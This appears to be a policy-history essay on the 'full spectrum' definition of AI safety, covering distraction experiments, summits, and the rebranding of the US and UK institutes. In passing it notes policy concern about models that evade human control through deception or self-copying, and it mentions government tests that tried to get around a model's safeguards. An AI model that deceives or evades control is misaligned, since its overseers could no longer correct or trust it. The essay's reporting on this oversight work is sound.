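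Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues described a simpler mechanism in 2023. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish which subjects get less attention when extinction by AI gets more. Attention might shift away from biased algorithms, or from a subject unrelated to AI, such as sport.

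### What five headlines do

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the argument on ordinary readers. They ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

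Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
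| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks an effect that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses, and a dash means they report no figure. The headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. They raised people's estimates of its capacity for immediate harm slightly, if at all.

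The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study. People who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less, which fits the distraction argument. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, which is not enough reason to dismiss the result. The third study gives more reason for doubt, because it was larger and did not replicate the drop. The plausible range for the effect, calculated from that study's reported P value, is about −0.2 to +0.4, so a small distraction effect is possible but one as large as in the second study is unlikely.

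Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. But they gave the two about the same score for impact, which is surprising if they had extinction in mind. Perhaps they did not think extinction was much worse than bias or lost jobs. Or the scale may have been too short to show the difference, since someone who rates mass unemployment nine out of ten can rate extinction only one point higher.

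Another survey points to the second explanation. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compares how registered American voters and AI experts rated 18 scenarios. Both groups thought existential scenarios, such as the collapse of civilization, were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, though voters thought them more likely than the experts did. Both groups also rated them considerably more damaging, which suggests that people do see such disasters as worse when a survey describes them explicitly.

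People in the safety camp welcomed the experiments. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". The writer objected to the phrase "sci-fi doom" in Hoes's announcement of the paper, but took it as a sign that any bias she had ran against the result. Hoes put the finding more cautiously in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

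Her caution is justified, since the experiments tested only one way that distraction might work. Participants could give everything a high rating, but an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. The existential headlines replaced no others, because the control group read nothing. In a newspaper, five stories about superintelligence might replace five about wrongful arrests, and readers could end up less worried about arrests because they never heard of them. Participants also gave their ratings after a single reading, so the results don't show what months of such coverage would do.

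Buolamwini's complaint was also more specific. She objected to people who minimize existing harms by saying that hypothetical existential ones are more important, and she thought this shifted money and legislators' attention. Reading that AI might kill everyone is different from hearing that wrongful arrests therefore matter less. Ratings from the public also can't show what foundations or legislatures do.

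### Laws, grants and searches

Swoboda and colleagues rely on Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the safety camp. In late 2023, after warnings of extinction had become prominent that spring, he compared several kinds of evidence and found little sign that present harms were getting less attention.

The first evidence came from policy. Biden's executive order of October 2023 also addressed present harms, although extinction had been in the news for months. Grunewald counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence that attention to extinction was crowding out present harms, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. He gave it less weight than the order, reasoning that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers. Swoboda and colleagues make the same point by comparing the summit to climate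 summits, which give global warming priority over air pollution. A critic could reply that someone still chose the summit's subject, and that Harris was objecting to that choice.

The second was money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also renewed its support for Hanna's Distributed AI Research Institute with $1.1 million over two years. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so these decisions may reflect what Ford's staff thought before the spring.

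Online attention was the third. Prominent critics, including Whittaker and Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage. Google searches for most of the people and topics in the comparison held steady or rose. Grunewald also estimated how searches for existential risk affected other searches. He found effects close to zero for most, a moderate fall for copyright and a moderate rise for the Algorithmic Justice League. He acknowledged that his statistical model left out other possible causes and was weak evidence.

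This evidence is now old, and it covers less than a year of heavy attention to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues extend the policy evidence only to 2024, mainly with Newsom's decisions. Rising totals also don't rule out distraction, because interest in every AI topic was growing after ChatGPT. The Algorithmic Justice League might have received even more money if extinction had stayed out of the news. To measure any loss, a researcher would need a comparison case in which interest in AI grew just as fast but nobody warned of extinction.

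Some evidence suggests that extinction draws less public attention than other concerns about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for organizations that campaign or advise on AI, argue that messages about existential risk have failed to mobilize people for long, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, critics of the safety camp have less reason to fear extinction talk, and perhaps less to gain by borrowing its vocabulary.

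### The missing experiment

That last point depends on how the word affects listeners, which none of these researchers measured. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, Schubert and colleagues varied the catastrophe, and Coleman and colleagues varied what people had considered or learned beforehand. None of them tested whether participants answer differently when a harm to one person is called "existential" rather than "devastating."

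Such an experiment would be cheap. Researchers could use Harris's example of the senior who loses his healthcare plan, and ask each group how serious his loss is and how much the government should spend on preventing such losses and on preventing human extinction. If "existential" raised the first two answers without changing the third, campaigners would have a reason to use the word and the safety camp would have little reason to object. If it lowered the third, the safety camp's worry about blurred meanings would have some support. The word might also make people take the speaker less seriously, especially if they learn that the senior got his plan back on appeal.

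## What became of the "full spectrum" definition of AI safety?

Governments took up Harris's definition of AI safety more readily than her use of the word "existential". In 2023 and 2024, officials in Britain and the United States made their new institutes responsible for both biased algorithms and engineered pathogens. In 2025 both governments renamed the institutes and removed bias from their remit, but kept engineered pathogens.

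### What governments agreed in November 2023

On the day of Harris's speech, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint statement at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they described the harms of daily life and the dangers of the most advanced models in separate paragraphs. The paragraph on daily life covers areas such as housing, employment, health and justice, and the signatories called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important". They used the phrase "particular safety risks" only for the most advanced models, where they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

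They also planned different work on each, welcoming what other international bodies were already doing about daily harms and setting their own agenda of shared research and testing for frontier models. They did not use "existential" for either. The United States therefore signed a text that separated the two kinds of risk on the same day that its vice president asked for a definition that joined them. Diplomats had negotiated the wording beforehand, so it is weak evidence of how delegates received her speech.

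The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) came closer to Harris's position the next day. It reported that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and that work on one did not exclude work on the other, though participants had "a range of views" about which should come first. Some had suggested that wider social risks might pose "an urgent threat to democracy, human rights, and equality". The LessWrong account of one roundtable used almost the same phrase, but with "existential" instead of "urgent".

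Harris told reporters that day that part of the American role had been "to require" some appreciation of the full spectrum of risks. She may have had some effect on the meetings, but Sunak had already promised on 26 October to deal with immediate harms too.

Biden's executive order, which Harris had come to London to present, didn't use her definition either. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets out eight principles. The first is that AI must be "safe and secure", and the dangers listed under it are in biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and other areas of national security. Separate principles cover workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The harms to the senior and the young father in Harris's speech would come under consumer protection and civil rights.

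The order also covered the danger Harris left out of her speech. Its definition of a powerful "dual-use" model includes one that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Biden's policy was at least as wide as Harris's spectrum, but it listed harms separately instead of grouping them under a single definition. This has a practical advantage, because each harm can have its own remedy and nobody has to argue that a landlord's biased software is a failure of safety.

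### Two institutes with wide remits

The British institute's first published plan covered both present harms and loss of control. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early tests: capabilities that criminals or terrorists could use, "societal impacts" (including biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the strength of safeguards against misuse, and loss of control. An early account of the institute's testing also included a promise to study the effects of advanced AI on individuals as well as on society.

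The plan covered only the most advanced systems. It would have excluded a police force's old face-matching software, even if many people had been jailed because of its matches. In her foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, used "existential" for AI's benefits instead of its harms, hoping to capture "the existential upsides of AI for future generations".

The American institute also began with a wide remit. According to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), it would deal with a "spectrum of risks", including dangers to the country, dangers to the public and violations of people's rights.

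The fullest official argument for this approach came from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president and has members from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the AFL-CIO and several universities. Its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) says that "AI safety is expansive" and urges the new institute to treat it that way. Its definition of safety covers both simple and advanced systems, and includes bias as well as chemical, biological and nuclear catastrophes.

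The committee's reason, which Harris had not given, was that safety depends on organizations as well as machines. Engineers in older fields had already learned this, and the committee's examples include the collapse of the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Chernobyl disaster. A self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians with darker skin has made a technical error, but a language model that writes a convincing scam email may be working perfectly, and the harm comes from the person using it. Testing only the model will miss the second kind of failure. The committee cited a survey in which 86% of evaluations of generative AI measured what the system could do, rather than how people used it or how it affected society.

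This argument is about how to find failures, so it works whether or not anyone's loss is "existential", a word the committee never used. It helps less in deciding what an institute with a few dozen staff should do first, because an expert on viruses cannot easily check a benefits system for racial bias. The committee also described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative", an assessment that was soon out of date. In February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee of "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security.

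The American institute's work was already narrower than its mission before Donald Trump returned to office. In November 2024 it and the British institute published the results of joint tests on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and tried to get around its safeguards. None of these tests would have found a faulty insurance algorithm. A small institute with early access to the most advanced models had an obvious reason to look for dangers that only those models might pose.

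### What survived the repeal

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Biden's order had contained both the civil rights principle and the duty to report safety tests to the government, so revoking it ended both.

Some of what Harris had announced in London survived. She had presented draft rules for federal agencies that used AI, and the final version of March 2024 had separate categories for systems that affect people's rights and systems that affect their safety. Harris said at the time that a veterans' hospital would have to show that a diagnostic system was not racially biased. Trump repealed Biden's order, and in April 2025 his Office of Management and Budget replaced the rules. The new rules merged the two categories into one,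 "high-impact AI", so on paper they joined rights and safety more closely than Biden's had. Agencies still had to test such systems before using them, assess their effects and give people a way to appeal.

The institute also survived, but in June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long served as a cover for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine rival countries' AI for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence, track international competition, and guard American companies against "burdensome" foreign rules. The statement does not list discrimination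 or individual rights among CAISI's tasks.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a turn from reducing long-term risk and holding companies accountable to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Both readings have support, since the wider mission disappeared but the tests for weapons continued, and a group worried about catastrophe would most want to keep those tests.

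### Britain's change of name

Four months earlier, on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle had announced at the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on how people might use AI to develop weapons, attack computer systems or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

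Kyle presented this as a clearer description of the same work. His written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), said that these were the priorities the staff had "always focussed on" and that their work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which listed bias and discrimination among the things to test for. LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* placed his statement alongside Sunak's promise to explore "all the risks", including social harms. Kyle may still have been right about how the staff spent most of their time.

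He did not deny that bias mattered, but wrote that other teams in his department were dealing with it. He pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and to work on checking AI products before organizations adopt them. The hosts of the Bletchley summit had used the same reasoning when they left discrimination to other bodies. Critics doubted that bias would get the same attention elsewhere. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", The Independent reported in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, found the change "disappointing", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

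Kyle still counted loss of control as a risk. He told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country could not ignore this. The AI Security Institute has since listed research on whether AI systems behave as intended, how to control those that don't, and whether they could copy themselves or do their own AI research, all of which are on the safety camp's agenda.

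The table compares what the two renamed institutes announced with the four cases in Harris's speech.

| Harris's case | Britain's AI Security Institute | CAISI in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A senior loses his healthcare plan to a faulty algorithm | Outside its stated focus | Not on its list |
| An abuser threatens a woman with deepfakes | Crime is in scope, but the example Kyle's officials gave was child abuse images | Not on its list |
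| A father goes to prison because of biased facial recognition | Left to other teams in Kyle's department | Not on its list |
| People cannot tell fact from fiction | No focus on free speech, though staff study how AI could influence people's views | Only foreign influence through rival countries' AI |

The British institute kept threats to humanity within its work, along with some threats to individuals, such as fraud and child abuse. It dropped the harms people suffer when a bank, insurer or police force uses AI badly without meaning to hurt them. "Security" suggests an attacker, and these cases have none. Loss of control has no human attacker either, so Kyle had to explain separately why it still belonged.

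The American government dealt with Harris's second case through criminal law instead. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. The House of Representatives had passed it 409 to 2.

The word "safety" is still in official use in some places. Australia has an AI Safety Institute, which agreed in May 2026 to share research on frontier models with Britain's AI Security Institute, as the UK government announced in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

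### Paris, New Delhi and the scientists' report

International summits moved away from safety in either sense. The French government called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About 60 countries signed a statement that AI should be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, but Britain and the United States refused to sign. British officials complained that the text did not adequately address national security, and Kyle renamed his institute later that week.

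That Paris list includes safety as one of seven qualities and mentions neither extinction nor imprisonment. India, which hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, similarly made "Safe and Trusted AI" one of the AI Impact Summit's seven themes, alongside others such as jobs, science and social inclusion. Delegates had more room to discuss discrimination than at Bletchley, but mostly under headings other than safety.

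Scientists made the most consistent attempt to cover the full spectrum of risks together. Governments at Bletchley had commissioned a review of the evidence, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The report sorts risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks from widespread adoption. Its first full edition, of January 2025, classed both bias and loss of control as malfunctions. It classed deepfakes that harm one person as malicious use, along with biological attacks that could harm millions.

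Sorting harms by cause avoids a difficulty in Harris's speech, whose examples have no common cause. It groups harms with similar remedies, whatever their size, and does not require deciding which are existential.

The 2026 edition kept the three categories but concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. The malfunctions category now covered reliability and loss of control, and bias no longer had its own section. The systemic risks were those to jobs and human autonomy. The report still covered harms to individuals as well as to humanity as a whole, but Harris's examples of the insurance algorithm and the facial recognition system were less central to it than in 2025.

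### Did joining the risks make safety partisan?

One explanation for these changes is the wide definition of "AI safety". If the term includes racial bias and disinformation, conservatives who object to government action on either may come to oppose all AI safety work, including tests for bioweapons risks.

Colwell forecast something like this in The Spectator the day after the speech, writing that AI had "so far avoided becoming partisan" but that the embassy audience had glimpsed "the camps to come". Colwell placed Elon Musk, Dominic Cummings (once Boris Johnson's chief adviser) and "the tech-y right" in one camp, which thought AI could kill everyone. The other camp included people like Harris and Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who was then an executive at Meta, Facebook's parent company. In Colwell's view, they regarded such fears as a cover for the real problem, bias. Colwell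 also argued that humans already wrongly cancel healthcare plans and imprison innocent people, and that AI might make fewer mistakes.

Harris had called threats to humanity profound, so she doesn't fit well in the second camp. The forecast about the right was half correct. Musk backed Trump in 2024, but the administration he helped elect sent Vance to Paris to play down safety. By 2026 Bernie Sanders, on the left, was one of the best-known politicians warning that machines might escape human control.

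Some writers do see a pattern closer to Colwell's. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to take the technology seriously and has ceded the debate to the right. Bracy, writing from the left in *The Critics are Right*, concedes that progressives risk losing the politics of AI, and cites the charge that they dismiss it as "fancy autocomplete". On this account, the parties are divided over how powerful they expect AI to become. Harris, who spoke of cyberattacks "at a scale beyond anything" yet seen, did not dismiss it. But Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, argues that AI has split the existing political divide in two, which fits a year when both parties had people who wanted to restrain the industry and people who wanted to let it grow.

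*Harris Calls for AI Censorship* (2023), from the conservative site NewsBusters, objected mainly to Harris's fourth question, about people who cannot tell fact from fiction, and took it as a demand for "immediate censorship". The article also quoted her definition, adding "(whatever that means)" after "full spectrum". Harris had not asked for censorship in that passage, and her policies on false content were mostly about labelling AI-generated material. But conservatives had complained for years that officials used "disinformation" as a reason to press social media companies into removing posts, so they were primed to hear her question as a call for censorship.

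The Republican platform of July 2024 said Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and it promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The complaint about leftwing ideas supports the explanation that grouping the full spectrum of risks together made safety partisan. The complaint about innovation would have applied to compulsory safety tests even if Biden had never mentioned civil rights.

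A year later, on 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. One of its examples was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. The order described diversity, equity and inclusion as "an existential threat to reliable AI".

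The order uses the word in the wider sense, and more loosely than Harris did. The threat it describes is to the reliability of a product, and a chatbot that draws Vikings inaccurately can be retrained. Trump's staff probably did not get the phrase from Harris, since "existential threat" was common in politics long before her speech. But because the order uses it, it is hard to argue that only the left uses the word in the wider sense, or that conservatives turned against safety because they disliked the word.

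The administration's AI Action Plan, released the same day, is better evidence of whether joining the two ends of the spectrum discredited both. It told NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. It also called for government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and for research on how to understand and control AI systems. The administration therefore rejected one end of the spectrum while funding the other. If joining them had discredited both, it would have dropped the tests too.

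Lutnick's complaint about censorship "under the guise of national security" is evidence on the other side, because he directed it at an institute whose best-known tests were about biology and hacking. Suspicion of one part of the definition had apparently spread to the whole institute, at least enough for it to be renamed.

Harris did little to keep the argument going. In her speech accepting the Democratic nomination in August 2024, she promised that America would lead the world in space and AI, and that "America, not China" would win the competition for the century. She listed no harms from AI. In *If Kamala Harris was the czar of anything, it would be AI*, Chakravorti found it strange that her work on AI had hardly come up in the campaign. If voters rarely heard of the "full spectrum", it probably did not change many voters' views of AI safety, though party officials and campaigners may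 have noticed it.

### Investors and China

Two other explanations do not depend on how anyone defined safety. The first is that investors wanted fewer rules. The New York Review of Books noted that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who supported Trump in 2024, run a venture capital firm with two AI funds worth billions. They had a financial interest in repealing Biden's order whether or not it mentioned equity. This explains the platform's complaint about innovation well, but it explains the complaint about "Leftwing ideas" less well, because a civil rights principle that mainly bound federal agencies cost investors little.

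The other is competition with China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower reported cost. Kyle mentioned it within the first minute of *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, as a sign of how unpredictable innovation could be. Lutnick's instructions to CAISI refer repeatedly to adversaries and competition. But the Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order six months before DeepSeek's release, so the release can explain the order's replacement better than its repeal.

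In Britain, Kyle took bias out of the institute's work even though he belonged to a centre-left Labour government that did not oppose civil rights law, so partisan dislike of Harris's definition can't explain his decision. He may have wanted to please Washington, and Fortune (2025) wrote that he had struck "a very similar note" to an appeal against being too cautious about AI. He also wanted economic growth, and announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release. In his letter to the parliamentary committee, he gave the plainer reason that the public expected an institute like this to deal with serious dangers.

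### The campaign against a ban on state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Congress had passed few AI laws, so the ban would have taken away much of the protection people had against AI harms, from deepfakes to catastrophe. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Opposition to the ban was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against it, seventeen Republican governors signed another, and more than 140 organizations, many of them concerned with civil rights, consumers or labour, signed a third. Unions also opposed it, as did safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "far too blunt an instrument" in *The New York Times*. On the right, Steve Bannon, Trump's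 former strategist, campaigned against it, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would have voted against the bill if she had known the ban was in it.

They had different reasons. The attorneys general listed state laws against explicit deepfakes, fake election material and software that sets rents. Greene objected that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, and that the federal government was overriding the states. Amodei worried about how fast the technology was advancing. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who helped lead the revolt in the Senate, feared that technology companies would keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

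Harris might have recognized much of this list, which covers individuals, institutions and, in the case of the safety groups, humanity. But the campaigners did not need her definition, or the word "existential", to work together. They shared an opponent and a request, which was to leave state laws alone. It was easier to agree on defeating a ban than on a single new law, because defeating the ban preserved the laws each group favoured. To campaign for a new law, they would have had to decide whether to put biased algorithms or dangerous models first.

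Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill that autumn, but the coalition held and they failed again. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force models to give false answers. It also asked for a proposed national law, and exempted state protections for children from being overridden. Bias remained the most partisan item on Harris's spectrum, while politicians in both parties still wanted to prevent harm to children.

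### The language of calls to slow down

A similar mix of people went further in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The introduction lists concerns ranging from people becoming economically obsolete and losing freedom, civil liberties and dignity to "even potential human extinction", but does not call any of them "existential". The list comes close to the full spectrum, except that it covers harms superintelligence might cause rather than harms AI has already caused, such as wrongful arrests.

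Sanders, who wants to halt new data centres, reserves the word "existential" for machines that escape human control. The AFL-CIO applied it to workers in February 2026, but it was asking states for new laws, not a halt to AI development. Among these campaigners, those who want to stop or delay AI either refer directly to extinction or reserve "existential" for the loss of human control, much as the safety camp did before Harris spoke.
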